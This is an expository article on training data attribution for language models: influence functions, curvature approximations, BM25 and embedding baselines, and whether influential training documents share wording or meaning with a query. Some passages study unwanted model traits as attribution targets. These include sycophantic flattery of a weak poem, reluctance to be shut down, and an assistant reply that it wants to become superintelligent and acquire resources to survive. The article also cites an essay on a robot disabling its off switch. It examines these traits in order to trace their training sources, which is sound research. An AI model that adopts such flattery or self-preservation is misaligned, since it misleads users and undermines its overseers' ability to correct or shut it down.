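# Token overlap and abstract influence in training data attribution for language models

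## What training data attribution measures

Training data attribution studies which documents in a language model's training data made the model more likely to produce a given output. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, usually from a corpus too large for anyone to read, and even its developers cannot readily tell which parts of the corpus led to a particular answer. Deleting a document, retraining the model and comparing the answers would test that document's effect, but this requires a full training run per document, so researchers estimate the effect instead. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes checking such estimates either by comparing them with the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data or by seeing whether documents already known to support an output rank at the top.

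Much of the debate concerns one estimator, the influence function, which comes from 1970s robust statistics. Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. In 2023, the Anthropic paper *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues) applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

### The inflation query

A query is a prompt and completion whose probability researchers trace back to training documents. One query used by Grosse and colleagues pairs the prompt "Inflation is often measured using" with the completion "the Consumer Price Index". For most of their experiments, they scored at least ten million documents, each a stretch of 512 tokens (words or word pieces) from the pretraining corpus.

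The document shown for the smallest model, which has 810 million parameters, is an economics textbook passage on nominal and real income. It contains the sentence "The most common measure of inflation is the Consumer Price Index (CPI)", and its score is 0.122. The document shown for the 52-billion-parameter model is a jumble of quiz questions and answers about gross domestic product. It mentions in passing that the Consumer Price Index is a usual measure of inflation, and its score is 0.055.

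These documents rank highest in a list that Grosse and colleagues had slightly filtered. They removed any document whose influence came almost entirely from a handful of its tokens, because such documents often looked irrelevant to the query. They left open whether those cases were errors of the algorithm or real influence.

### Loss and gradient

During training, the model reads a document and at each position assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss measures how badly it did:

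$$\mathcal{L}(z,\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log P(z_t \mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1};\theta)$$

Here $z$ is the document, $z_t$ is its $t$-th token, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, or weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its predictions. A token adds about 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it probability 0.5, and about 4.6 if the model gave it probability 0.01.

The gradient of the loss, written $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$, is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Training repeatedly moves the weights a small step against the gradient, using one batch of text at a time.

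Each document has its own gradient, and so does a query. For the query, Grosse and colleagues take the gradient of the log-probability of the completion given the prompt, $f(\theta) = \log p(\text{completion} \mid \text{prompt};\theta)$. If the completion is "the Consumer Price Index", only the log-probability of those words counts towards $f$. The prompt affects $f$ because the model conditions on it, but $f$ does not include the probability of the prompt itself.

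### The influence formula

The influence of a training document $z_m$ on the query is

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m) = -\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta)$$

The derivation is short. Suppose training has found the weights that minimise the average loss over all $N$ documents. At that minimum the gradient of the average loss is zero. Now give $z_m$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$ in the objective. The minimum shifts by some small amount $\Delta\theta$, and at the new minimum the gradient must again be zero. To first order this means

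$$H\,\Delta\theta + \varepsilon\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\theta = -\varepsilon\, H^{-1}\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta).$$

Multiplying the shift by the query's gradient gives the change in the completion's log-probability, and dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives the formula.

The rightmost factor is the document gradient. With the minus sign, it is the direction in which extra training on this document would push the weights.

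$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It describes curvature, or how sharply the loss over the whole corpus rises as the weights move away from the minimum in a given direction. The document barely shifts the minimum in a steep direction, where even a small move worsens predictions on a lot of other text, but shifts it much further in a flat direction, where moving has little effect on the loss over the rest of the corpus. The curvature correction multiplies the document's gradient by the inverse, $H^{-1}$, which shrinks it along steep directions and stretches it along flat ones.

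The last factor is the query gradient, which converts the shift in the weights into a change in the completion's log-probability. The document makes the completion more likely if the score is positive and less likely if the score is negative.

A made-up model with two weights shows how much the correction can matter. A document pushes both weights up by 1, and the query's log-probability rises by 1 per unit of the first weight and by 0.5 per unit of the second. Multiplying the two gradients directly gives a score of 1.5, two thirds of it from the first weight. If the curvature is 10 along the first weight and 0.5 along the second, dividing by the curvature changes the document's pushes to 0.1 and 2. The score becomes 1.1, with less than a tenth of it from the first weight. A different document that pushes mainly on the second weight could now rank above this one.

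### The scale of the scores

Adding one more copy of a document to a corpus of $N$ documents corresponds to $\varepsilon = 1/N$. Removing one corresponds to $-1/N$, and because the estimate is linear, the two estimated effects are equal and opposite. Grosse and colleagues interpret their scores as the effect of one added copy. A score of 1 means that the log-probability of the whole completion rises by 1, which multiplies its probability by $e$, about 2.72. On this reading, the textbook passage, which scored 0.122, would raise the probability of "the Consumer Price Index" by about 13 percent in the small model, and the quiz text, which scored 0.055, would raise it by about 6 percent in the large model.

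The absolute numbers call for some caution because the paper's formula gives a rate per unit of $\varepsilon$. Dividing by $N$ gives the effect of a single copy, but the paper's definition of the score omits this step. The omission doesn't affect rankings, since the factor is the same for every document, and most of the argument about attribution is about rankings.

A single document seldom has much influence. Across eight queries that Grosse and colleagues plotted for the 52-billion-parameter model, influence scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. Influence is also unevenly spread. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of documents accounted for between 12 and 52 percent of all positive influence, depending on the query. The top-ranked documents are a sample of the most helpful among a great many that each helped a little, so they don't identify a single source for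 what the model knows about inflation.

### What the estimate approximates in a real network

The derivation assumed that training ends at a unique minimum. In large networks, however, many different settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, and developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) add in *Under the Influence* that the loss surface often curves downwards in some directions, in which case the formula with the plain Hessian is not well defined.

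In practice researchers replace $H$ with $G + \lambda I$. $G$ is the Gauss–Newton Hessian, an approximation whose curvature is never negative for the usual losses, and $\lambda$ is a small positive number, the damping term, that makes the matrix invertible. This repair changes what the score estimates. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out what the repaired formula approximates and named it the proximal Bregman response function. It is the set of weights that solves

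$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i\big(\theta,\theta^s\big) \;+\; \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

where $\theta^s$ are the weights at which training actually stopped. The first term is a Bregman divergence, a measure of how far the new predictions on each training document depart from the ones the trained model already makes. The middle term puts a little more weight on the document in question. The last one penalises distance from the final weights. With $\varepsilon = 0$ the solution is $\theta^s$ itself, however early training ended, and that is why the construction works where the classical one fails. A more recent paper, *Steering by Influence* (2026), puts the point strongly: the damped Gauss–Newton version is no approximation of the classical influence but the exact influence for this other object.

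The score measures how the finished model would change if one document received slightly more weight while the model's predictions on everything else stayed close to their current values. A model trained without the document could be quite different.

Bae and colleagues measured the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining, and split it into five parts. Three arise because influence estimates approximate the proximal Bregman response instead of the result of retraining: starting from the trained weights instead of from scratch, the damping term, and the unfinished training. The other two are approximation errors, one from treating the response as linear and one from solving the equations inexactly. The first three accounted for most of the mismatch in every kind of network they tried, including a small two-layer language model. On a handwritten-digit task, influence estimates for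 a simple network correlated at 0.98 with the proximal Bregman response and at −0.55 with retraining from scratch. For a deeper image network, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.09. They deleted only twenty examples per network, so the individual correlations are rough, but the gap between the two sets of correlations is hard to attribute to noise.

Whether this is a defect depends on what one wants to know. Bae and colleagues argue that for a partly trained network, much of the change measured by retraining comes from training for longer, which obscures the document's own effect. Retraining is also noisy, because two runs on the same data give different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) therefore redefines attribution as a change in the distribution of models that training could produce.

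A score computed from the final weights does not show how training produced them. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) points out that influence functions ignore when in training the model saw a document and cannot distinguish between stages of training. Grosse and colleagues expect the method to miss large reorganisations inside the network, such as the formation of new circuits. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of actually reweighting or filtering a language model's data. A high score is decent evidence that the finished model is sensitive to a document, but weaker evidence that the model would have lacked the behaviour if it had not been trained on that document.

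### EK-FAC, gradient similarity and BM25

The curvature matrix of a model with billions of weights is too large to store or invert. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) treats each layer separately and approximates its curvature using two much smaller matrices, one describing the signals entering the layer and one describing the gradients at its output. It then re-estimates the curvature along each of the directions these matrices define. The resulting approximation takes little compute to invert.

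Gradient similarity skips the curvature correction, in effect assuming that the loss has the same curvature in all directions. It scores a document by how closely its gradient aligns with the query's.

BM25 is a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. It uses no gradients and no language model. Grosse and colleagues used a variant of it to preselect candidate documents in some of their searches, and warned that this hides influence between texts with few words in common. Later studies use BM25 as a baseline that an attribution method should beat.

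The inflation query shows how accounting for curvature changes the results. Grosse and colleagues ranked 100,000 documents for this query on the 810-million-parameter model, using both EK-FAC and plain gradient similarity. The top document was a news item on Social Security payments that explains how the government measures inflation under EK-FAC, and a glossary of terms for damaged used cars under gradient similarity. Of the top 50 documents, 36 under EK-FAC contained "consumer price index", "measure" or "inflation", compared with 10 under gradient similarity. EK-FAC also tracked the proximal Bregman response more closely on this model, so in this case the top documents from the more accurate method shared more words with the query.

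### The dispute

It is still unclear why the textbook passage scored so highly, because it states the fact needed to answer the query in almost the same words as the query. A method that responded only to the string "Consumer Price Index" would have picked it, and so would one that responded to the fact.

Token overlap and abstract influence can appear separately within a single model, depending on which layers are used to compute the scores. When Grosse and colleagues recomputed the scores for the 52-billion-parameter model using only its lower or only its upper layers, the top documents for the inflation query again contained "Consumer Price Index". With the middle layers alone, the top document was a guide to economic indicators such as the trade deficit, consumer confidence and house prices that did not contain the phrase.

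Grosse and colleagues (2023) report that as models grow, the most influential documents come to resemble the query more in theme than in wording. But other researchers find that the top-ranked documents mostly share words with the query, and that BM25 is better than influence-based scores at finding the documents that state a fact. Sindlinger and colleagues summarise the 2023 paper as showing that surface features drive influence scores, but that description fits its smallest model much better than its largest.

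The disagreement matters most for traits, dispositions that show up across many prompts, such as flattery or reluctance to be shut down. Attribution extends to traits without new mathematics. *Concept Influence* (2026) lets the quantity under study be any differentiable function of the weights, such as the loss summed over a set of prompts on which the trait appears. The resulting list of documents is harder to interpret. According to Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, a plain-language companion to the 2023 paper, a model that spliced together passages from its training text should have influential documents expressing nearly identical thoughts, while documents related only by theme would be a sign that it had acquired higher-level concepts. In the first case, a developer could look for the sources of a model's reluctance to be shut down by searching the corpus for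 sentences like the ones the model produces. In the second, the sources might include stories about survival that never mention a computer, and such a search would miss them.

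## Ways a training document can resemble a query

When researchers say that an influential document is related to a query, they can mean at least six different things.

The document may share tokens with the query, even if they mean different things in each text. Models process text as word pieces, so the token overlap between two texts can differ from the overlap a person sees. For example, if someone capitalises every other letter of a text, a reader still finds the same words, but the model receives mostly different tokens. The document may also be a paraphrase or translation of the query. It may share only the topic, regardless of what it claims about that topic. It may share a procedure, as two long divisions with different numbers do. Or it may share an attitude or trait, as when someone in the document flatters, refuses or hedges in the way the assistant does in the query.

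The word "semantic" can cover every kind of resemblance listed here except shared tokens, and authors use it for different kinds. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) calls two documents semantic duplicates if they have the same meaning in a different form, and its main example is translation. *Concept Influence* applies the word to broad behaviours such as sycophancy, a habit of flattering the user. A finding that models draw on "semantically related" documents could therefore be true of a French text influencing an English answer but false of stories about courtiers teaching a model to flatter.

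Kazdan and colleagues describe meaning as layers, from broad topic at the top to wording at the bottom, so two texts can match at one layer and differ at another. Translation fits this scheme well, since a translated text matches the original at every layer except wording. Attitude is harder to place, because two refusals on unrelated subjects share an attitude but not a topic. A similar pattern appears in real data. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) inspected which fine-tuning examples various methods treat as neighbours. Safety refusals often appeared alongside statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date, though the two share neither meaning nor topic. On mathematics and code, the methods tended to agree on examples that share a procedure, in that they break a problem down in the same way.

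### Five candidates for one flattering reply

Suppose a user shows an assistant a weak poem and asks for an opinion. The completion is "Your poem is beautiful. Every line shines with feeling, and the last one moved me to tears. Please change nothing." It has twenty words, all different. Here are five made-up training documents:

- A railway notice: "Every seat with tears in it is moved to the last carriage. Please change trains when the lamp shines, and leave nothing on the line."
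- A paraphrase, in reply to an equally weak poem: "What lovely verses you have written! They glow with emotion, and I was weeping by the close. Leave them exactly as they are."
- A French translation, also in reply to a weak poem: "Votre poème est magnifique. Chaque vers brille d'émotion, et le dernier m'a ému aux larmes. Je vous en prie, n'y changez rien."
- A story: "The king read out his limping ode. The courtier, who had winced twice, wiped his eyes and swore that Homer would have envied it."
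- An essay against flattery: "Telling a friend that every poem is beautiful is no kindness. If the last line falls flat, say so, and show how to change it."

The table gives the share of the completion's twenty words that each document contains. It leaves out the prompt because the influence score concerns the probability of the completion.

| Document | Words in common | Share | Other resemblance to the query |
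|---|---|---|---|
| Railway notice | 14 | 70% | None |
| Essay | 10 | 50% | Topic; opposes the trait |
| Paraphrase | 3 | 15% | Meaning, topic, procedure, trait |
| Courtier story | 2 | 10% | Trait; topic, loosely |
| French translation | 0 | 0% | Meaning, topic, procedure, trait |

Ranking by shared words puts the two documents without flattery first and the three in which somebody flatters a bad poet last. The only words the paraphrase and the story share with the completion are "with", "and" and "the".

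The essay is on the same topic as the flattery and contains the phrase "poem is beautiful", but it recommends the opposite behaviour. Training on it could make "beautiful" more likely after "poem is", but it could also push the model towards frank criticism. We therefore can't tell from its resemblance to the query whether its influence score would be positive or negative.

Even the paraphrase counts as flattery only because the poem is bad, since the same sentences would be honest praise for a good poem. Flattery depends on how the reply relates to the poem, so no measure based on the reply alone can detect it.

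### Entailing and influential documents

The obvious good source for a factual query is an entailing document, which states or implies the fact. An influential document is one that raises the probability of the completion, for whatever reason. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal et al., 2024) distinguishes between the two when tracing an 8-billion-parameter model's factual answers back to the 365 million passages in its training corpus.

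Chang and colleagues prompted a model for the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema. According to the top-ranked passage, he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a sensible guess but does not entail it. Another prompt was about where Alemayehu Shumye died (Addis Ababa), and the top-ranked passage was a biography of a different Alemayehu, a political scientist in California. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model with no information about a person may rely on associations between names and nationalities. In a third case, the model wrongly gave English as the language of the word "Présent", and a page repeating that an entry was "only available in English" ranked third. Such a page may make "English" a more likely answer to any question about languages.

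Sindlinger and colleagues found similar partial support in much smaller models. For a fact that links two names, influential sentences often mentioned only one of the names, or expressed the relation ("capital of") for a different country. For grammar, they suggest that a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could support "the boy hurt himself" even though it has no reflexive pronoun.

These documents fail to entail the answer for different reasons. The biography shares a first name with the query, which is token overlap. The Amsterdam passage helps only a model that connects the city with the language, which is arguably a more abstract kind of influence than that of a sentence stating the fact in the query's own words. So influence isn't necessarily superficial just because few of the top results entail the answer.

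To check influence more directly, Chang and colleagues trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved document and measured how much the probability of the answer changed, a test they call a tail-patch. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, used it to compare relevance with influence on a 7-billion-parameter model. One method retrieved documents whose internal representation in the model was similar to the query's, and another, LoGRA, used compressed gradients with a curvature correction. A language model acting as judge rated the first method's top documents 2.83 out of 5 for relevance and LoGRA's 2.49, but LoGRA's had the higher tail-patch score, 0.546 compared with 0.144. Documents can therefore seem relevant, and be similar to the query in the model's internal representation, yet have little effect on the answer. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026)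 also retrieves training data by similarity inside the model, but does not claim that the retrieved data influenced the output.

A trait query has no fact for a document to entail, so the closest match is a document that displays the trait. Li and colleagues describe a possible case. They searched for fine-tuning examples that two gradient-based methods ranked first for many queries but that representation similarity did not retrieve. In one, a user asks for a hateful monologue, supposedly to document an alternate reality, and the assistant voices concern, adds a disclaimer and then complies. The queries it ranked first for were not jailbreak attempts; one was about the psychological effects of verbal abuse, and another about negligence and consumer protection. Li and colleagues suggest that the model reuses a pattern of disclaiming and complying. If so, the example and the queries share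 a procedure or attitude but little subject matter. The evidence is thin, though, because they went looking for such cases and did not retrain the model without the example. A document may also rank first for many different queries just because it has a large gradient. Chang and colleagues had this problem with long, irrelevant passages until they rescaled every gradient to the same length.

### Measures based on words

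An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words, and n-gram overlap counts the runs that two texts share. With *n* = 1, this gives the share in the table above. Longer runs filter out coincidences such as the railway notice, but in the flattery example the essay scores highest. The completion has 17 pairs of adjacent words, excluding pairs that span a full stop. The essay contains three of them, the notice two, and the other documents none. Developers commonly use n-gram overlap to check whether test questions have leaked into training data, but *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) warns that it misses translations, summaries and paraphrases.

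BM25 refines the count. In a common version, the score of document $d$ for query $q$ is

$$\sum_{w\in q}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{N-n_w+0.5}{n_w+0.5}\right)\cdot\frac{c_{w}\,(k+1)}{c_{w}+k\,(1-b+b\,\ell_d/\bar{\ell})}$$

where $N$ is the number of documents, $n_w$ is how many of them contain the word $w$, and $c_w$ is how often $w$ occurs in $d$. The logarithm gives rare words their extra weight. The fraction grows with repetition but levels off, and the ratio of the document's length $\ell_d$ to the average length $\bar{\ell}$ stops long documents from winning by bulk; $k$ and $b$ are constants. The weighting makes "the" and "and" nearly worthless, which pushes the paraphrase and the courtier story even closer to zero. It does nothing about the railway notice, where "tears" are holes in a seat.

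*IdioLink* (2026) tests this weakness with phrases that have both a literal and an idiomatic sense. BM25 scored 59.07 out of 100 for how well relevant documents fill the top ten results, but only 36.04 for how much of the full relevant set it recovers. The second score is low because many relevant documents express the meaning without the phrase, while documents that use the phrase in the wrong sense match it perfectly. On fine-tuning data, Schoenegger and Roth found that repeated prompt templates often determined which examples BM25 selected, since two examples can match because both open with the same stock instruction.

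### Embedding similarity

An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers and is trained to give related texts similar lists. Researchers usually compare two lists by the cosine of the angle between them. The method is meant to match related texts even when their wording differs, but it only partly succeeds. *What Are You Token About?* (2022) found that words shared by a question and its answer passage remained a dominant signal in embedding-based search. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) gives the example of "esteban gomez" failing to match "estevao gomez".

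Newer embedding models may depend less on shared words. In *What the Query Remembers* (2026), the better a model was at finding classical Arabic poems, the less its results followed shared words, with a correlation of −0.73. However, only nine models were tested, and the pattern did not appear on a second dataset. Schoenegger and Roth tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Between different families of methods, only word overlap and embeddings predicted each other with more than 65 percent accuracy, where guessing gives about 50. This doesn't prove that wording drives the embeddings, since texts on the same subject tend to share words, but it makes embeddings a poor choice for ruling out token overlap.

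According to *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), n-gram checks and ordinary embedding search both miss translated test questions, and only embedding models trained on several languages detect them. An English-only embedding could therefore give the French reply to the poet a low score for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

An embedding can also track one kind of resemblance better than another. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, checked whether the top document retrieved for a test example had the same label as that example. A small embedding model matched the label "safe" or "unsafe" 90.6 percent of the time, against 83.2 percent for LoGRA. On a collection of 66 language tasks, the embedding model matched the type of task only 50.6 percent of the time, against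 85.4 percent.

They also fine-tuned a model on 100 random subsets of each dataset and correlated the resulting losses with each method's predictions. On the safety data, the correlation was 0.27 for both the embedding and LoGRA. On the 66 tasks, it was 0.01 for the embedding and 0.20 for LoGRA. Someone who had tried only the safety data would have concluded that embedding similarity predicts influence as well as gradients do.

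A high cosine similarity is a reason to check whether two texts match, but it doesn't establish even that they have the same meaning. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) compared programming problems with training text and found that the rate of true duplicates rose almost steadily with cosine similarity, but semantic duplicates were still sparse and hard to find.

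### Human and model judges

People can be told to look for one kind of resemblance and ignore the rest, but they are slow, so many studies use a model as judge. Chang and colleagues used a model trained to decide whether a passage entails a fact. They checked by hand 100 passages the model had labeled as entailing and 100 it had labeled as not entailing, and found a false positive rate of 13 percent and a false negative rate of 11 percent. Over half of the errors involved borderline passages that imply the fact without strictly entailing it.

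Shared words also sway general-purpose language models when they act as judges, which is more worrying. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested called passages relevant far more often than human judges, who did so 33 percent of the time, and that query words in a passage seemed to influence the models. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) added sentences to irrelevant passages to see what would change the ratings. Most models gave only middling grades when the added sentence matched the query's meaning without using its words. When the added sentence was the query itself, Gemma rated most of the passages perfectly relevant, though Mistral and Qwen were largely unaffected. A study that used a judge like Gemma to decide whether top-ranked documents are related in meaning would therefore mistake some token overlap for related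 meaning.

The judge in Li and colleagues' comparison gave 1 for "completely irrelevant", 3 for "same broad topic" and 5 for "nearly identical". On that scale, the essay against flattery deserves at least a 3 and the courtier story probably deserves no more than a 3, so the judge could give the same grade to a document that condemns the trait and one that displays it.

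## Why gradient-based scores favour shared tokens

An influence score multiplies the gradients of a query and a training document. Token overlap affects the score through the arithmetic of these gradients, most strongly at the input and output ends of the network. The score therefore may not follow the texts' meaning as the model represents it, even though both gradients come from the model's internal computations and the score doesn't compare words directly.

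### Activation similarity and error similarity

Most of a language model's weights sit in linear layers. At each position $t$ in a text, a linear layer takes in a list of numbers $a_t$, its input activation, and multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$ to produce the output $s_t = W a_t$. When the model has made its predictions, training works backwards from the loss and gives the layer an error signal $\delta_t$ at each position. The error signal is the rate at which the loss would change with each entry of $s_t$. The gradient for the layer's weights is a sum over positions:

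$$\nabla_W \mathcal{L} = \sum_t \delta_t\, a_t^{\top}$$

Each term is a grid of numbers, one for every pairing of an entry of the error signal with an entry of the activation. Now take a query with activations $a_t$ and error signals $\delta_t$, and a document with activations $a'_u$ and error signals $\delta'_u$. Multiplying their two gradients entry by entry and adding up the results gives

$$\sum_t \sum_u \,(a_t \cdot a'_u)\,(\delta_t \cdot \delta'_u)$$

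This is the layer's contribution to the score without curvature correction. It compares every position in the query with every position in the document. For each pair of positions, the activation similarity measures how similarly the layer represents the two contexts, and the error similarity measures whether the two positions push the layer's output in the same direction. The score multiplies the two similarities, so a pair with nearly identical contexts adds nothing if the error signals are unrelated.

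Grosse and colleagues point out that the activation at a position carries information from all the earlier tokens as well as the word there, and that the error signal carries information from the later tokens that the position helps to predict. A long document also has more positions, and so more terms in the sum. Rescaling all gradients to the same magnitude offsets this, but it has side effects for short texts, which a later section covers.

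### A worked example

The role of shared tokens is easiest to see at the output layer, which produces one number per token in the vocabulary. The model converts these numbers into probabilities, and the error signal is the list of these probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the token that actually came next.

Suppose the query ends "The last line moved me to tears", and only three words could come last: "tears", "laughter" and "sobs". The model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Since the actual last word is "tears", the error signal is (−0.8, 0.5, 0.3).

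One training document ends "The old train seats are full of tears" and another "The final verse reduced me to sobs". To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the model makes the same three predictions in both. The sentence about seats then has the same error signal as the query, and the error similarity is

$$(-0.8)^2 + 0.5^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.98$$

The paraphrase has the error signal (0.2, 0.5, −0.7), because its next word was "sobs". Its error similarity with the query is

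$$(-0.8)(0.2) + (0.5)(0.5) + (0.3)(-0.7) = -0.12$$

Suppose the activation similarity is 0.2 for the sentence about train seats, whose context is unrelated, and 0.9 for the paraphrase. The products are then 0.196 and −0.108, so the sentence about train seats ranks above the paraphrase, which counts as slightly harmful.

This is correct given how the score is defined. The query's log-probability depends only on the word "tears", and training on the paraphrase makes "sobs" more likely in contexts like this one, partly by taking probability away from "tears".

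The same holds for a vocabulary of any size. If the next word is $i$ in the query and $j$ in the document, and the model's predictions at the two positions are $p$ and $p'$, the error similarity is

$$\mathbb{1}[i=j] \;-\; p'_i \;-\; p_j \;+\; \sum_k p_k\, p'_k$$

where the first term is 1 if the two words are the same and 0 otherwise. Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens. When the model is unsure what comes next, the other three terms are usually close to zero, so the error similarity is close to 1 for matching words and close to 0 for all others. The output layer's contribution is then roughly a count of the next words that the two texts share, with each match weighted by the similarity of the contexts.

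Words that the model predicts easily add little to the score even when they match. If the model had given "tears" a probability of 0.9 at both positions and each other word 0.05, the error similarity would have been 0.015 instead of 0.98. BM25 also discounts common words, but its discount depends on how many documents contain the word, whereas this one depends on how predictable the word is in its context.

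One step below the output layer, synonyms also contribute to the score. The output layer stores a vector for each word. Leaving aside a normalisation step, the error signal it passes down is the average of these vectors, weighted by the predicted probabilities, minus the vector of the word that came next. Next words with similar vectors therefore produce similar errors. If "tears" has the vector (1, 0), "laughter" (0, 1) and "sobs" (0.9, 0.1), the average is (0.47, 0.53). The error is then (−0.53, 0.53) when the next word is "tears" and (−0.43, 0.43) when it is "sobs". The error similarity with the query is now 0.56 for the seats and 0.46 for the paraphrase. With the same activation similarities as before, the paraphrase scores much higher, with a product of 0.41 compared with 0.11 for the seats.

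The vectors are invented, and a real model may not place synonyms so close together. But the example shows that the same two texts can rank in opposite orders depending on which layer the gradients come from.

### The embedding layer

In the embedding layer, shared tokens affect the score through the activations instead. This layer is a table with one row of weights per token, and the model looks up the row for each token it reads. In effect, the layer's input is a list with a 1 at the token's place and 0 everywhere else. The activation similarity of two positions is therefore 1 if they hold the same token and 0 otherwise. Two texts with no tokens in common get a score of zero from this layer, even if their meanings are close.

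Yeh, Taly and colleagues nevertheless recommended using this layer alone in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022). They adapted TracIn, which adds up gradient products over several training checkpoints and applies no curvature correction. Their models were mostly small BERT-family transformers, fine-tuned to assign labels such as "toxic" to a text. They did not test models that generate text.

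Sharing a word is necessary for a positive score here but isn't enough, because the error signal reaches the embedding layer through all the layers above it and so depends on context. Yeh and colleagues compared sentence pairs that each contained the word "not" once. The word contributed 0.34 to the score between "I do not like him" and "I do not like to read", but −0.05 between "I do not like him" and a sentence beginning "She not only started playing the piano", where "not" negates nothing.

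They also traced one training comment's influence on two test comments. The training comment, labelled non-toxic, tells someone who is "too lazy to fix tags" to "end it". A test comment calling someone "too lazy to remember anything" scored −9.2, and "lazy" accounted for −7.6 of that. The other test comment mentions "the lazy days of summer" and then advises the reader to end their life. It scored −3.45, with −3.12 from "end" and only −0.25 from "lazy". Both test comments contained both words, but each score came mainly from the word used in a similar way to the training comment.

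Texts with no ordinary words in common can still get a score, because BERT-type models add the same start and end tokens to every input, and the error signals at these tokens depend on the whole text. In one example, the two tokens contributed 1.15 to the score between a pair of sentences about disliking someone and a pair about disliking reading, but −0.05 when the second pair was about learning the piano.

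To test whether the scores reflected real effects, Yeh and colleagues removed the highest-scoring training comments for each of 40 test comments, between 10 and 100 at a time, and retrained the toxicity classifier. On average, the model's prediction for the correct label fell by 0.100 when they chose the comments with the embedding-layer score and by 0.013 when they used last-layer gradients. They also built a score that keeps the last layer's error similarity but replaces its activation similarity with TF-IDF, a word-overlap measure closely related to BM25. Removing the top comments by this score lowered the prediction by 0.067. In this setting, replacing activation similarity with word overlap made the last-layer score better at finding comments that affected the prediction.

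Word overlap was much less useful when small words could reverse the answer. On a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, the TF-IDF version lowered the prediction by only 0.004, while a variant of the embedding score that keeps each text's ten most important words lowered it by 0.198.

Yeh and colleagues then limited the search to the tenth of the toxicity data that shared the fewest words with the test comment. With the embedding table frozen during training, removing the comments chosen by the embedding score lowered the prediction by 0.018, a somewhat better result than last-layer methods achieved. The advantage disappeared when they left out the start and end tokens and other very common tokens. With the table free to change, as it normally is, removing comments chosen by any of the methods made no difference to the prediction. Comments that shared few words with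 the test comment seem to have had little effect on its prediction. For these classifiers, the preference for shared words therefore at least partly reflected what the model had learned from.

Yeh and colleagues attributed the last layer's poor results to cancellation, in which different examples push the same weights strongly in opposite directions, inflating their scores although the weights barely change. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, found little or no correlation between the amount of cancellation in a layer and how useful its scores were. They corrupted part of the training data in eight language-understanding tasks, removed the 30 percent of examples with the worst scores, and retrained. On Mistral 7B, the largest of their four models, the first half of the attention layers gave the best results. The embedding layer was the best choice for TracIn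 only on the smallest model, RoBERTa-Large.

These rankings are not very stable. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, removing examples by any layer's scores did no better than removing them at random. On Mistral, TracIn scores from the last layer rose from twelfth place to joint first when each validation example voted on which training examples to remove, instead of contributing to an average. Vitel and Chhabra also measured how well each layer detects bad data, not how much its scores depend on shared tokens. Their results are a reason not to rely on the embedding layer alone, but they don't show that its scores depend any less on shared tokens.

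### Lower, middle and upper layers

Grosse and colleagues computed influence only for the multilayer perceptron layers, which process each position separately and hold most of a transformer's weights. They treated the embeddings and attention weights as fixed, so their scores leave out the embedding layer's exact token matching. But the perceptron layers just above the embeddings receive activations that still largely identify the current token, and those just below the output receive error signals that largely identify the next token. The middle layers are furthest from both the embeddings and the output.

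Their results by layer fit this account. For the inflation query, only the middle layers returned a top document without the phrase "Consumer Price Index". In another query, a user asks an assistant about its goals, and the assistant replies that it wants to become "super intelligent" and acquire resources "in order to survive and thrive". With only the upper third of the 52-billion-parameter model's layers, the top document was a management text about organisations that learn fast enough to "survive and thrive". With the lower third, it was an article about fake "superintelligent" video and surveillance. With the middle third, it was an essay arguing that a robot sent to fetch coffee would have a reason to disable its own off switch.

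The essay contains the words "super intelligent", so it has some token overlap, but it is also the only one of the three documents about a machine with the goals described in the reply. Grosse and colleagues ran these searches only on the 10,000 documents that scored highest across all layers, so they could have missed a document with influence through the middle layers alone.

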